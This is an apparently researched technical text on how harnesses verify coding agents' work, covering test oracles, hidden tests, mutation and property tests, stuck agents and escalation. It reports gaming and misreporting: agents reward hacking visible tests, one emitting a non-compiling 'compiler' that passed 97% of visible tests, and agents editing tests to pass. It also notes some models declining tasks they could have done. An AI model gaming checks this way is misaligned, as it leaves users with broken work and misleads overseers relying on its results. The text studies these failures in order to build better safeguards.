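Jarmak allows three verdicts in such a record: accepted, rejected and indeterminate. Indeterminate means there is no proof that the check ran on the intended code, and it calls for rerunning the check rather than changing the code. Each rerun gets its own entry under the same revision, so the record shows if a check passed only on the third attempt. Any edit creates a new revision, which has no verdict yet. If the harness files the verdict under a branch name instead, a pass also applies to later commits on that branch that haven't been checked.

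These are engineering recommendations rather than measured improvements. Jarmak calls the evidence on execution-based gates thin and advises teams to measure the effect on their own systems. Clean checkouts also take time because each one reinstalls the dependencies. A harness can save time by running a quick check in the agent's directory after each turn, and the full check only once the quick one passes. If the main branch has changed in the meantime, the agent's work needs another check with the new code, because the full check tested it only with the version the agent started from.

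## What a command's pass or fail does not show

The record at the end of the previous section shows that 213 tests passed on revision 3f9c2e1, but not whether any of them used an invalid date. A harness can run the right command on the right code, read the exit code correctly, and still accept unfinished work, because the exit code depends only on the checks someone wrote.

### What a pass establishes

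A test consists of an input and an assertion about what the program does with it. A pass establishes that every assertion that ran was true for the input it ran on. The task is finished only if the program does what the user asked for on every input that the request covers. A pass therefore shows that the task is finished only under two further conditions:

- The assertions are strong enough. If the program satisfies an assertion on some input, it also does what the user wanted on that input.
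- The inputs are representative. If the program does what the user wanted on the tested inputs, it also does so on the rest.

In the `--since` task, the inputs aren't representative, because no test uses an invalid date. If a test did use one but checked only that the program didn't crash, the assertion would be too weak. A coverage tool wouldn't reveal this weakness, because it reports which lines of code the tests execute, whether or not an assertion checks the result.

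For most programs, no amount of testing can establish that the tested inputs are representative. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years, so a tester can only take samples and may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concludes that testing can prove that a program has bugs but never that it has none. He proposes that programmers stop treating the mechanism as a black box and structure programs so that people can reason about why they are correct.

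Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a test does rule out bugs on the inputs it tried, and that a tester can try every input if there are only finitely many. Reading a date is nearly such a case. There are 100 million strings of the form YYYY-MM-DD, and at ten microseconds each, a test can try them all in about 17 minutes. But the tester also needs to know which strings are real dates and what the program should do with the others.

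### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. The paper compares real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if it never accepts incorrect behaviour, and complete if it never rejects correct behaviour. In general, an oracle can't be both.

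The survey by Barr and colleagues describes several sources of oracles. A formal specification can define the right output, and an earlier version of the program can supply it for behaviour that shouldn't change. Some behaviour, such as crashing, is wrong in almost any program, so a test can check for it without any information about the task. When none of these is enough, a person has to judge. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that the survey covers, only 56 dealt with cases where a person has to judge.

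The `--since` task needs more than one source of expected results. The old version of the program is a good oracle for checking that existing reports stay the same, because a test can run both versions and compare the output. It can't show how to handle invalid dates, because it has no `--since` option. Looking for crashes doesn't help either, because the faulty program prints a full report without crashing. Other software isn't a reliable guide, because some date libraries turn 30 February into 2 March. Only the user's request determines what should happen, and a check command can enforce it only after somebody has read the request and written a test.

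### Verdicts on the small task

Suppose that the agent ends its turn with the unfinished `--since` code. Three judges look at the same work:

| Judge | Standard | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check command, `npm test` | The project's tests | Exit code 0 | Finished |
| Grader model, told "all tests pass" | That sentence | A passing test run in the transcript | Finished |
| Grader model, told all three requirements | The user's request | A passing test run, but no run with an invalid date | Not finished, if it notices the gap |

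The command and the first grader both apply their standard correctly, but the standard omits a requirement. Replacing the command with the first grader would add a model call and a chance of misreading the output, without making anyone more likely to notice the omission.

The second grader can notice that evidence is missing. A test run can't do this, because a test that nobody wrote has no effect on the exit code. However, the grader may overlook the gap, as many of the judges in earlier sections did. A test is more dependable once someone has thought of the case:

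```bash
./report --since 2026-02-01 > /dev/null || exit 1
if ./report --since 2026-02-30 > /dev/null; then
  echo "The program accepted an invalid date" >&2
  exit 1
fi
```

The script's first line checks that a valid date works, and the rest checks that an invalid one fails. With this script in the test suite, `npm test` fails every time it runs on the unfinished code. A grader can therefore be most useful before the check exists, when someone can use its feedback to decide which test to add.

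### Who wrote the check

The agent's code can't influence a requester who writes tests before the work starts, but those tests cover only what the requester thought of, which may not be much. In Multi-step SWE, for instance, the faulty layout program passed all the visible tests, only 2 of which covered floats.

If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests afterwards, an exit code of 0 shows only that the code matches the model's own reading of the task. The result is then close to a self-assessment, even though it comes from a command. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stop once the visible tests or their own tests pass.

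A third party can also supply the tests. Many languages, protocols and file formats have a conformance suite, a set of tests that check whether a program follows the specification. The people who wrote the suite had not seen the agent's code or its interpretation of the task, and they have often collected unusual cases over many years. Zeng and colleagues use the official Lua tests, PHP's own tests and a Samba suite for file sharing. But a conformance suite covers only its specification, and no outside organisation has written one for a company's report tool.

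Even without a test suite, an agent can sometimes find an independent comparison. One Multi-step SWE task concerns DWARF, a format for the information that debuggers use. In a run that passed, the agent built the same programs with versions 4 and 5 of the format and compared the results. This comparison exposes an address-range error that Claude Fable 5.1 left in its code in a failed run. It works without a list of correct ranges because two descriptions of the same program should agree.

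### Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can overstate an agent's work. The reference solutions for its 30 tasks range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. The agent receives a specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping data separately, but a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

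Each program's gap is its visible pass rate minus its hidden pass rate. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 did 43 to 48 percentage points worse on the hidden ones. Larger projects had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points for projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, so at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden test. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

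Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", meaning the agent optimises the measure instead of the user's goal. Most of the reward hacking wasn't deliberate. In one database, the agent wrote separate code for each kind of query, and each piece passed its own tests. But the code for grouping couldn't find a column that a join had brought in. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

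Ordinary mistakes will also produce a gap. If three features each work in 90% of cases, independently of one another, a test that needs all three will pass only about 73% of the time. The gap therefore measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the code, whatever the cause, which is still what someone relying on a check command needs to know.

Adding visible tests for combinations had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on a C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that can do the work but hasn't received the right feedback, and may not help if the combinations are hard to implement. More rounds of refinement didn't reliably close the gap either.

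All the models had similar scores on the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores, so the visible tests barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. The study's models included GPT-5.2-Codex and several open-weight models. Current models are stronger and may have smaller gaps, but Multi-step SWE, which tested much newer models, suggests that the problem persists. The hidden tests are also a finite sample, so a program with no gap may still have faults.

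### Code that passes but that maintainers would refuse

Work can pass even hidden tests written by people and still be rejected by human reviewers. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, grades an agent's fix with tests from the change that originally resolved the issue. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 fixes by AI agents and decide whether they would merge each one. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

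METR found that maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests, depending on the model. To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68% of these. After adjusting for this, the maintainers would still refuse about half of the agents' passing fixes. The agents scored an average of 24.2 points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests (standard error 2.7).

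Only some of these refusals show that the tests were wrong to accept a fix. Some fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to a maintainer but perhaps not to someone who just wants a `--since` option. Others didn't resolve the issue or broke something else, which are faults people expect tests to catch.

Unlike in ordinary review, the maintainers couldn't run tests and the agents couldn't respond to comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems, so its result doesn't set a limit on what agents can do. It does show that code can pass its tests and still not be good enough for a maintainer to approve.

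### Correct work that fails

A test can also be stricter than the user's request. Suppose a test for `--since` requires the exact message "Invalid date: 2026-02-30". A program that prints "2026-02-30 is not a valid date" will fail, although the user only asked for an error.

OpenAI found many cases of this kind in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or 82 problems:

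- In 49, the tests enforced details of the implementation that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention.
- In the other 7, the flaws were of various kinds.

In a problem from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. An agent that fixes the issue with a differently named function fails before any assertion runs. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only one.

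OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the reviewers were right, at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed, which would be the share if the other 362 problems had no flaws. OpenAI had created the Verified set to remove flawed problems, and three experts reviewed every candidate.

METR found fewer false rejections. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid fixes for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share with wrongly rejected fixes could be as high as about 19%. METR also didn't restrict its sample to problems that a model kept failing, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

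OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that too and withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of them, or 27.4% of all tasks. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the audit may have missed some faults.

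This audit found that overly strict tests and missing requirements lead to false rejections, while tests with low coverage let incomplete work pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the reviewing agents did so in 4.1%. Low coverage may be harder to notice because it doesn't produce a failure to investigate.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the engineers'. So models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Incomplete work could pass where test coverage was low, and a model may have learned details in training that the description omits. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter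 called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the release notes of the web framework Django.

False rejections are often less serious in an ordinary agent loop than in these benchmarks, where the agent couldn't see the tests or their output. An agent that reads "cannot import name 'get_annotation'" can add the function and pass on its next turn. But it may also trust an incorrect test and change correct code to pass it.

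### Making a pass more informative

#### Tests that fail before the change

SWE-bench uses two groups of tests to make sure that a pass reflects the agent's work. Tests for the fix must fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Regression tests must pass on both, to check that the rest of the program still works. Multi-step SWE likewise tests each step's new requirements with cases that the previous code fails.

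A test that expects an error can also pass because of the wrong error. Before anyone adds `--since`, the report tool probably rejects it as an unknown option, so a test that only requires an error for `--since 2026-02-30` would pass on the old code. The script above avoids this by first requiring a valid date to work, so it fails until the option exists.

In the bug-fix procedure from the previous section, Anthropic has the engineer commit the failing test before requesting the fix. The working model writes the test, but the engineer can check it before there is a fix that it could have been written to match. Anthropic calls such a test "proof the bug is gone" if the agent can't rewrite it, but the test proves this only for the inputs it covers. For example, a fix that rejects 30 February may still accept a thirteenth month.

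#### Tests the agent cannot change

If the agent can edit the tests, it can turn a failure into a pass without improving the code, perhaps because it concludes that the test is wrong. Anthropic suggests a hook that blocks edits to test files while the agent is fixing a bug. A reviewer can also reject any change that touches a test, or the harness can restore the original tests and their settings before the final run.

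Locking the tests preserves any omissions and mistakes they had at the start. Some tasks also require changes to existing tests. If a user asks for a different date format in every report, the old report tests have to change, and someone other than the model doing the work should approve the new ones.

#### Tests the agent cannot see

An agent can't fit its code to the particular cases in hidden tests, so passing them is better evidence that the code works in general. But the agent also loses useful feedback, and it can fail because of a requirement that appears only in those tests. If the harness reports every failure in detail, the agent gradually learns what the tests check.

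Zeng and colleagues reduce the risk of unfair hidden tests by deriving the instruction and the tests from the same material. They also test only through the interface that the instruction describes, so a correct solution can have any internal structure. Experienced engineers then compare each instruction with its tests. In many steps, the agent also gets some visible tests, which it can use to confirm its reading of the task.

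#### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite notices faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The changed copies are called mutants, and a test "kills" a mutant by failing on it. The score is

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it.

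Suppose the `--since` filter keeps a row if `row.date >= since`. The only test has rows for 1 March and 3 March, filters from 2 March, and expects the row for 3 March.

| Mutant | Rows it returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | 3 March | Survives |
| `>=` becomes `<=` | 1 March | Killed |
| `>=` becomes `==` | None | Killed |
| Condition removed | 1 and 3 March | Killed |

The score is 3/4, or 75%. One mutant survives because no test has a row on the starting date. Adding a row for 2 March to the test and to the expected result kills this mutant and raises the score to 100%.

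The program still ignores invalid dates. Mutation testing can show that a line of code is poorly tested, but it can't change a line that the agent never wrote. It is also slow, because a one-minute test suite takes 50 minutes for 50 mutants unless the tool runs them in parallel or selects the relevant tests.

#### Property-based tests

An ordinary test checks a few examples that somebody chose. A property-based test states a rule and has a tool generate many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For `--since`, the rules could be:

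- Every row in the filtered report has a date on or after the starting date.
- Every row that the filter removes has an earlier date.
- Any string that isn't a calendar date produces an error.

Several rules are necessary because a program that always returns an empty report would satisfy the first. The third can expose the fault with invalid dates, including forms the test's author didn't think of, if the tool generates some. The test needs an oracle, such as a calendar library, to decide which strings are valid. If the program uses the same library, both may make the same mistake.

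A rule can also relate two runs of the program. For example, moving the starting date later should never add rows to the report. Barr and colleagues call this metamorphic testing and classify it as a partial oracle, since it can detect some wrong answers even when the right answer is unknown.

#### Differential tests

A differential test gives two programs the same input and compares their output. For the existing reports in the `--since` task, one program is the version from before the agent's change. Zeng and colleagues use the method to compare database engines written by agents with the standard version of SQLite, and to replay recordings of an old application's behaviour against the agent's updated version.

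Comparing a program's output with that of a reference program avoids the need to write an expected answer for every input, so it works well with large numbers of generated inputs. But the reference program has to be right. In Multi-step SWE, one agent accepted a faulty result because the previous release produced the same one. If the user wants behaviour that differs from the reference, somebody also has to derive an exception to the comparison from the request.

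### Satisfying a check without doing the work

Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. The clearest case in SpecBench is the C compiler task, where an agent's program passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones because it didn't compile anything. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The harness kept the fake because it selected the attempt with the highest visible score.

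Deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench, but their frequency depends on the model and the setting. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

Since a test run executes the agent's own code, Zeng and colleagues treat that code as potentially hostile. Their protections include the following:

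- The verifier rebuilds the program from its source code in a separate environment.
- The program runs under an account that can neither read the expected answers nor change the score.
- For optimisation tasks, the verifier generates new inputs for each check. For public conformance suites, it also uses altered versions of the tests, with answers that the agent hasn't seen.
- The tests include cases where the right result is unusual. Some Lua programs, for example, must stop with an error, so an interpreter that never reports errors will fail.
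- A failed build, a missing test or a timeout counts as a failure.

The team also attacked its own checks during development. After each successful attack, it added a protection and tested it against both the attack and the reference solutions. Testing against the reference solutions matters because a protection that rejects correct work would replace false passes with false failures.

Reading the code can reveal what the tests miss. According to Zhao and colleagues, Gabor and others found that model judges detected exploits better than hidden tests did. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study by Deshpande and others in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of exploits. A model's review is therefore a useful addition to protections such as hidden tests, but it can't replace them.

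## Tasks that cannot be finished and loops that stop late

Suppose the `--since` task now has a test for invalid dates, but the source folder belongs to the system administrator and the agent can't write to it. The test correctly fails after every turn, but its exit code is 1 whether the agent needs one more edit or can never finish. A loop driven only by the command therefore keeps prompting the agent until it reaches a limit.

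Whether a task can be finished depends on the circumstances. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, defines feasibility relative to what the agent may do, what it knows and what resources it has, so a weak agent's failure doesn't make a task infeasible. The administrator could make the folder writable in seconds, and the `--since` task would be feasible again. The loop therefore needs a way to stop and report the obstacle to someone.

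### Ending without success

When the working model decides whether it has finished, it can also report that it is blocked. In Codex, it sets the goal's status to "blocked". The continuation prompt that 60ke quotes allows this only after the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive goal turns. OpenAI also advises users to write a "blocked stop condition" into the goal. If a benchmark can't run, for example, Codex should stop and report what it tried, what it found and what it needs from the user.

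The `/goal` evaluator in Claude Code is a grader model that can return "impossible" when it judges that the condition can never be met. Claude Code then clears the goal and records it as failed, with the evaluator's reason. The evaluator reads only the transcript, so it can detect a refused write from the tool output but can't test whether another approach would work. Anthropic's documentation gives no error rate for the "impossible" verdict.

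A check command can report an obstacle if its author anticipated it. A script that begins with `test -w src || exit 3` returns 3 when the source folder isn't writable, and the harness can treat 3 as "blocked" instead of "try again". The script will miss a full disk or an expired password unless someone adds a line for each.

Limits on turns, time and cost eventually stop the loop when an obstacle nobody anticipated keeps the agent from finishing. A turn limit doesn't restrict how long a single turn runs, and a time limit also counts the minutes the agent spends waiting for slow tests. A cost limit controls what the user pays. Reaching any of these limits doesn't show whether the task is finished. A limit that the harness enforces holds even when a model loses count, unlike one written into a `/goal` condition.

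A harness can also stop the loop when it detects no progress. If the working model answers the `/goal` grader for several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code ends the loop and returns control to the user, with the goal still set. The cap of eight consecutive refusals by a stop hook works similarly, and Anthropic lets users raise it for checks that need more rounds. Both rules catch an agent that has stopped acting, but miss one that keeps running commands to no effect. To catch that, a harness could compare the code and the list of failing tests after each turn, and stop if neither has changed for three turns. An agent that makes a pointless edit every turn would still get past this rule.

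For some errors, the harness can tell without a model whether the task is only delayed or cannot be finished. Claude Code clears a goal when the account runs out of credit or the model is unavailable, because only the user can fix these problems. It leaves the goal active after a rate limit or an overloaded server.

### When an agent has enough evidence to stop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents behave when they get stuck. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and adds one of twelve blockers to the environment. Eight models worked on the tasks with a budget of 80 steps, where a step is one response from the model and the result of any tool it calls. The study collected 19,371 runs, including some without a blocker.

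| Blockers | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Six lasting barriers | The source folder is read-only | Look for a permitted fix, then ask for help |
| Three limits on testing | The agent can't read the tests | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
| Two temporary faults | A Git call fails once | Try again |
| One mismatch | The reported bug is already gone | Report that there is nothing to fix |

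To judge whether an agent stopped at the right time, the researchers marked an evidence point in each run, which is the first step at which the agent had seen enough to identify the problem. They did not mark one where the fault was temporary or there was no blocker. For each blocker, a card hidden from the agent listed the required observations, and a program compared the card with the agent's tool calls and their output, without using a model.

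A single error is often not enough evidence. If the source folder belongs to the administrator, the agent must have had a write refused, and must also have either seen who owns the file or been refused when it tried to change the permissions. If a software package is missing, the agent must have failed to import it and failed to install or download it. If the connection to the execution service is lost, the rule requires three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two.

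These thresholds are specific to the experiment. An agent that has passed the evidence point has good reason to ask for help, but the rule doesn't prove that no repair would work.

Agents without a special tool for requesting help reached the evidence point, where they had the information they needed to stop, in 98.6% of the 4,344 runs with lasting barriers. They used up their budget in 33.5% of the runs, always after reaching that point, so an instruction to investigate further would not have helped them in those runs.

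The researchers then repeated the runs with a tool called `escalate_to_human`, which ends the run and files a ticket describing the problem. In the 4,271 pairs of runs where the agent reached the evidence point in both conditions, the share that hit a limit fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it. Agents reached the evidence point after about 7.5 steps in both conditions, but the average number of tool calls they made afterwards fell from 38.9 to 17.5.

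Agents without the tool could already stop and mark their work as unverified. The tool came with an instruction to use it for lasting problems, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The benefit varied greatly between models. The following figures cover all the runs with lasting barriers:

| Model | Hit a limit without the tool | Hit a limit with the tool | Filed a ticket when it could |
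|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |

Agents that keep going may also try workarounds that violate their instructions. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes the same risk for impossible tasks.

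The researchers set a limit of 80 steps because normal work rarely needs more, and 98.5% of runs with no fault or only a temporary one finished within it. But an agent that identifies a lasting barrier at step 8 can still waste the remaining 72 steps. A lower limit would reduce this waste but would also cut off more runs that would have succeeded.

Detecting repeated commands would help with only some models. When the agents lost the execution service early, 79.3% of Kimi K2.5's calls past the evidence point exactly repeated an earlier call, compared with 5.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Haiku was equally stuck but kept varying its commands.

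### A monitor for a model that ignores the tool

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely exhausted its budget, but it also rarely asked for help. It usually submitted its work as unverified, which leaves the barrier in place. Chen and colleagues therefore added a rule-based monitor to the harness in a separate experiment with this model. The monitor detects patterns in the tool output, such as a refused write, administrator ownership and a refused permission change on the same file. When a pattern is complete, the harness lists these observations, prompts the model to consider what work is still possible, and offers a partly completed ticket, but the model still decides what to do.

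The test paired each of 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five lasting barriers, giving 510 runs with the monitor and 510 without. The model had the escalation tool in both conditions. It asked for help in 16.3% of runs without the monitor and 42.5% with it. After each request, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued with its remaining steps. The share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% without the monitor to 21.8% with it.

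Most of the gain came from tasks with files that the agent couldn't read or couldn't write to. When source files were unwritable, the model solved 43 of 102 tasks with the monitor and 2 without. When connections were lost, the number solved fell from 32 to 26 with the monitor, which sends no reminder in these cases because repeated connection errors don't show whether the loss is permanent. On tasks without a barrier, the model solved 49.0% with the monitor and 50.3% without. The monitor sent no reminders in those runs, so reminders can't explain the difference.

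The rise in solved tasks also depends on somebody removing the barrier. A script did this immediately in the experiment, but in an unattended overnight run a ticket may wait until morning, though the agent stops spending money in the meantime.

### What a useful handover contains

The person who receives a ticket has to know what is blocked, what the agent has done so far, what help it needs, and when work can resume. In one ticket, Gemini 3.5 Flash reported that the source directory of sqlparse, a Python library, was read-only and that it had tried and failed to change the permissions. It requested write access and wrote that work could continue once the files were writable.

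In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 tickets about lasting barriers and judged 74.1% sufficient to act on. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% were incomplete about the agent's progress. For example, a reader might learn that a folder is read-only but not whether a fix already exists or whether anyone has tested it. OpenAI advises that progress reports in Codex state what the agent has verified, what remains, and whether it is blocked.

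The ratings come from a model, and no human checked them. Terra also rated its own tickets highest, judging 92.1% of them sufficient. Terra wasn't told which model had written each ticket, but the research on self-preference suggests that hiding the name may not remove the bias.

### Giving up too early

An agent that asks for help at the first error fails tasks because of faults that would have cleared on their own. In ImpasseBench, the execution service sometimes rejected two calls and then recovered. Agents with the escalation tool faced this fault in 816 runs and handed the task over in ten, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5. In all ten, the agent had written no code when it handed over, and it failed the task. In 14 similar runs, the same two models continued after a failed edit and produced a patch every time, and eight of the patches passed the hidden tests.

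Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% when it had the tool, but the drop isn't statistically significant. Its nine early handovers account for at most 4.4 of those 6.4 percentage points. Across all models, the tool made little difference to success on these faults.

Codex's rule of three consecutive turns guards against this mistake, but it applies the same threshold to every blocker. An agent learns as much from one explicit "read-only file system" error as from three, whereas a lost connection may be worth retrying several times. The cards in ImpasseBench set a separate threshold for each blocker, which is possible because the researchers knew every blocker in advance.

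Agents also struggle to recognise when there is nothing to do. When the reported bug was already gone, they responded appropriately in 10.7% of runs without the escalation tool and 11.5% with it. A loop that runs its check first would avoid this if a test covers the bug.

Another way to avoid wasted work is to ask whether a task is feasible before the agent begins. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed from each task the tools that every successful run had used, which left 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. Human reviewers confirmed this for about 94% of a sample. The tasks involved calling software services rather than programming. When nine models judged whether each task was feasible, they wrongly went ahead in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. The researchers report that dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average error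 rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

These rates mean little without the success rate on solvable tasks, because a model that refused every task would never wrongly go ahead. The two models that most often recognised impossible tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also completed the fewest of the original, solvable tasks, about 51% and 50%, compared with 57–60% for the others. They may have declined some tasks they could have done, although weaker use of the tools would also lower their completion rates.

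### Working on after the fix is correct

A loop can also keep running after the task is finished. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long agents continue after their code first becomes correct. A program between the agent and the model saved the current patch after every step without altering the agent's files. After the run, the researchers ran the benchmark's tests on each distinct patch. The agent did not see the tests or the results.

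If an agent produces its first correct patch at step F and stops at step S, its termination lag is S − F steps, or (S − F)/S of the run. An agent that produces its first correct patch at step 30 and stops at step 46 has a lag of 16 steps, or 35% of its run.

The lag figures in the table are medians for runs that ended with a correct patch. The last two columns cover every run that reached a correct patch at some point.

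| Model and benchmark | Steps after the first correct patch | Share of the run | Broke the fix, then repaired it | Broke the fix and ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, SWE-bench Multilingual | 18 | 37% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 57 | 60% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 56 | 54% | 31% | 8% |
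| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 36% | 8% | 4% |

Agents used 48–63% of these extra steps to verify the work, for instance by running tests, and another 15–29% to read files or review changes. Late steps also tend to use more compute than early ones because the model processes a longer context. For Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Verified, the context typically grew by 78% between the first correct patch and the end.

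Stopping every run at its first correct patch would therefore save a lot of work but add relatively few solved tasks. For Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, the published percentages imply a gain of about 0.5 to 4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

No harness can apply this rule to a new task, because the rule relies on the benchmark's tests to recognise the correct patch. The agent has to judge its patch by the tests it can see or write, and a wrong patch may pass those too. The study found that, among runs that eventually reached a correct patch, the first patch was wrong in 18% for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified and in 62% for Seed-OSS on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. An agent that stopped after its first patch would have failed in all of these runs. Some of the checking that looks wasteful afterwards is therefore necessary for the agent to find out whether it has finished.

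The measurement also leaves out any benefit from work after the first correct patch, because a patch that already passes the benchmark's tests can't score higher. METR's review by maintainers showed that code can pass such tests and still need changes. Tidying the code or fixing an untested case during the lag improves the work, but the study counts those steps as delay.

A check command at the end of a turn doesn't shorten the lag, because most of the extra steps happen before the agent hands back control. A harness could run a quick check after each edit and save every version that passes. The agent can continue verifying, and if a later edit fails the check, the harness can restore the last saved version. This protects a correct fix from damage that the check can detect, but it doesn't show that the saved version was correct.

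## Repeating and combining verdicts

An agent loop gets a completion verdict after every turn and ends at the first acceptance, so even a judge that is usually right has many chances to accept unfinished work. A harness can require two judges to accept before stopping, but this helps less the more often both make the same mistakes.

### Stopping at the first acceptance

Suppose each turn independently yields finished work with chance s. On any turn, a judge with false-acceptance rate a and false-rejection rate r accepts finished work with probability s(1 − r) and unfinished work with probability (1 − s)a. The loop ends at the first acceptance, whichever kind it is, so the share of acceptances that are false is

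(1 − s)a / ((1 − s)a + s(1 − r))

With s = 0.1, a = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the share of accepted versions that are unfinished is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.09), or one third. The share is this high even though the judge rejects 95% of unfinished versions, because nine in ten of the versions it checks are unfinished.

A single verdict has the same one-third share of false acceptances. Repetition increases the number of tasks that end in an acceptance of either kind. For 100 tasks, the expected numbers are:

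| Turns allowed | Correctly accepted | Falsely accepted | Never accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 86.5 |
| 5 | 34.4 | 17.2 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 51.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 63.0 | 31.5 | 5.5 |

After one turn, the user knows that most of the tasks still need work. After 20 turns, nearly all of them are marked finished, 31 or 32 of them wrongly.

The share of acceptances that are false also grows with the number of turns if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and on each turn the agent has a 50% chance of finishing an easy task and a 1% chance of finishing a hard one. With the same judge, 14% of the acceptances on the first turn are false. If every loop runs until it gets an acceptance, 45% are false, because the easy tasks are accepted early and most acceptances on the hard ones are mistakes.

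*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern when models made repeated attempts at programming problems and human-written unit tests decided which attempt to accept. Once the researchers penalized code that passed the tests but contained subtle bugs, further attempts soon brought diminishing and then negative returns. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. The paper concludes that a weaker model can't reach top-level performance by sampling more if the tests miss too many faults. The attempts were independent, unlike the turns of an agent loop.

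### When turns are not independent

A deterministic command returns the same result every time it runs on the same code. In the `--since` task, a test suite with no test for an invalid date accepts the unfinished program on every run, so running it again can't reveal the fault. For this fault, a is 1, and the loop ends as soon as the agent passes the existing tests.

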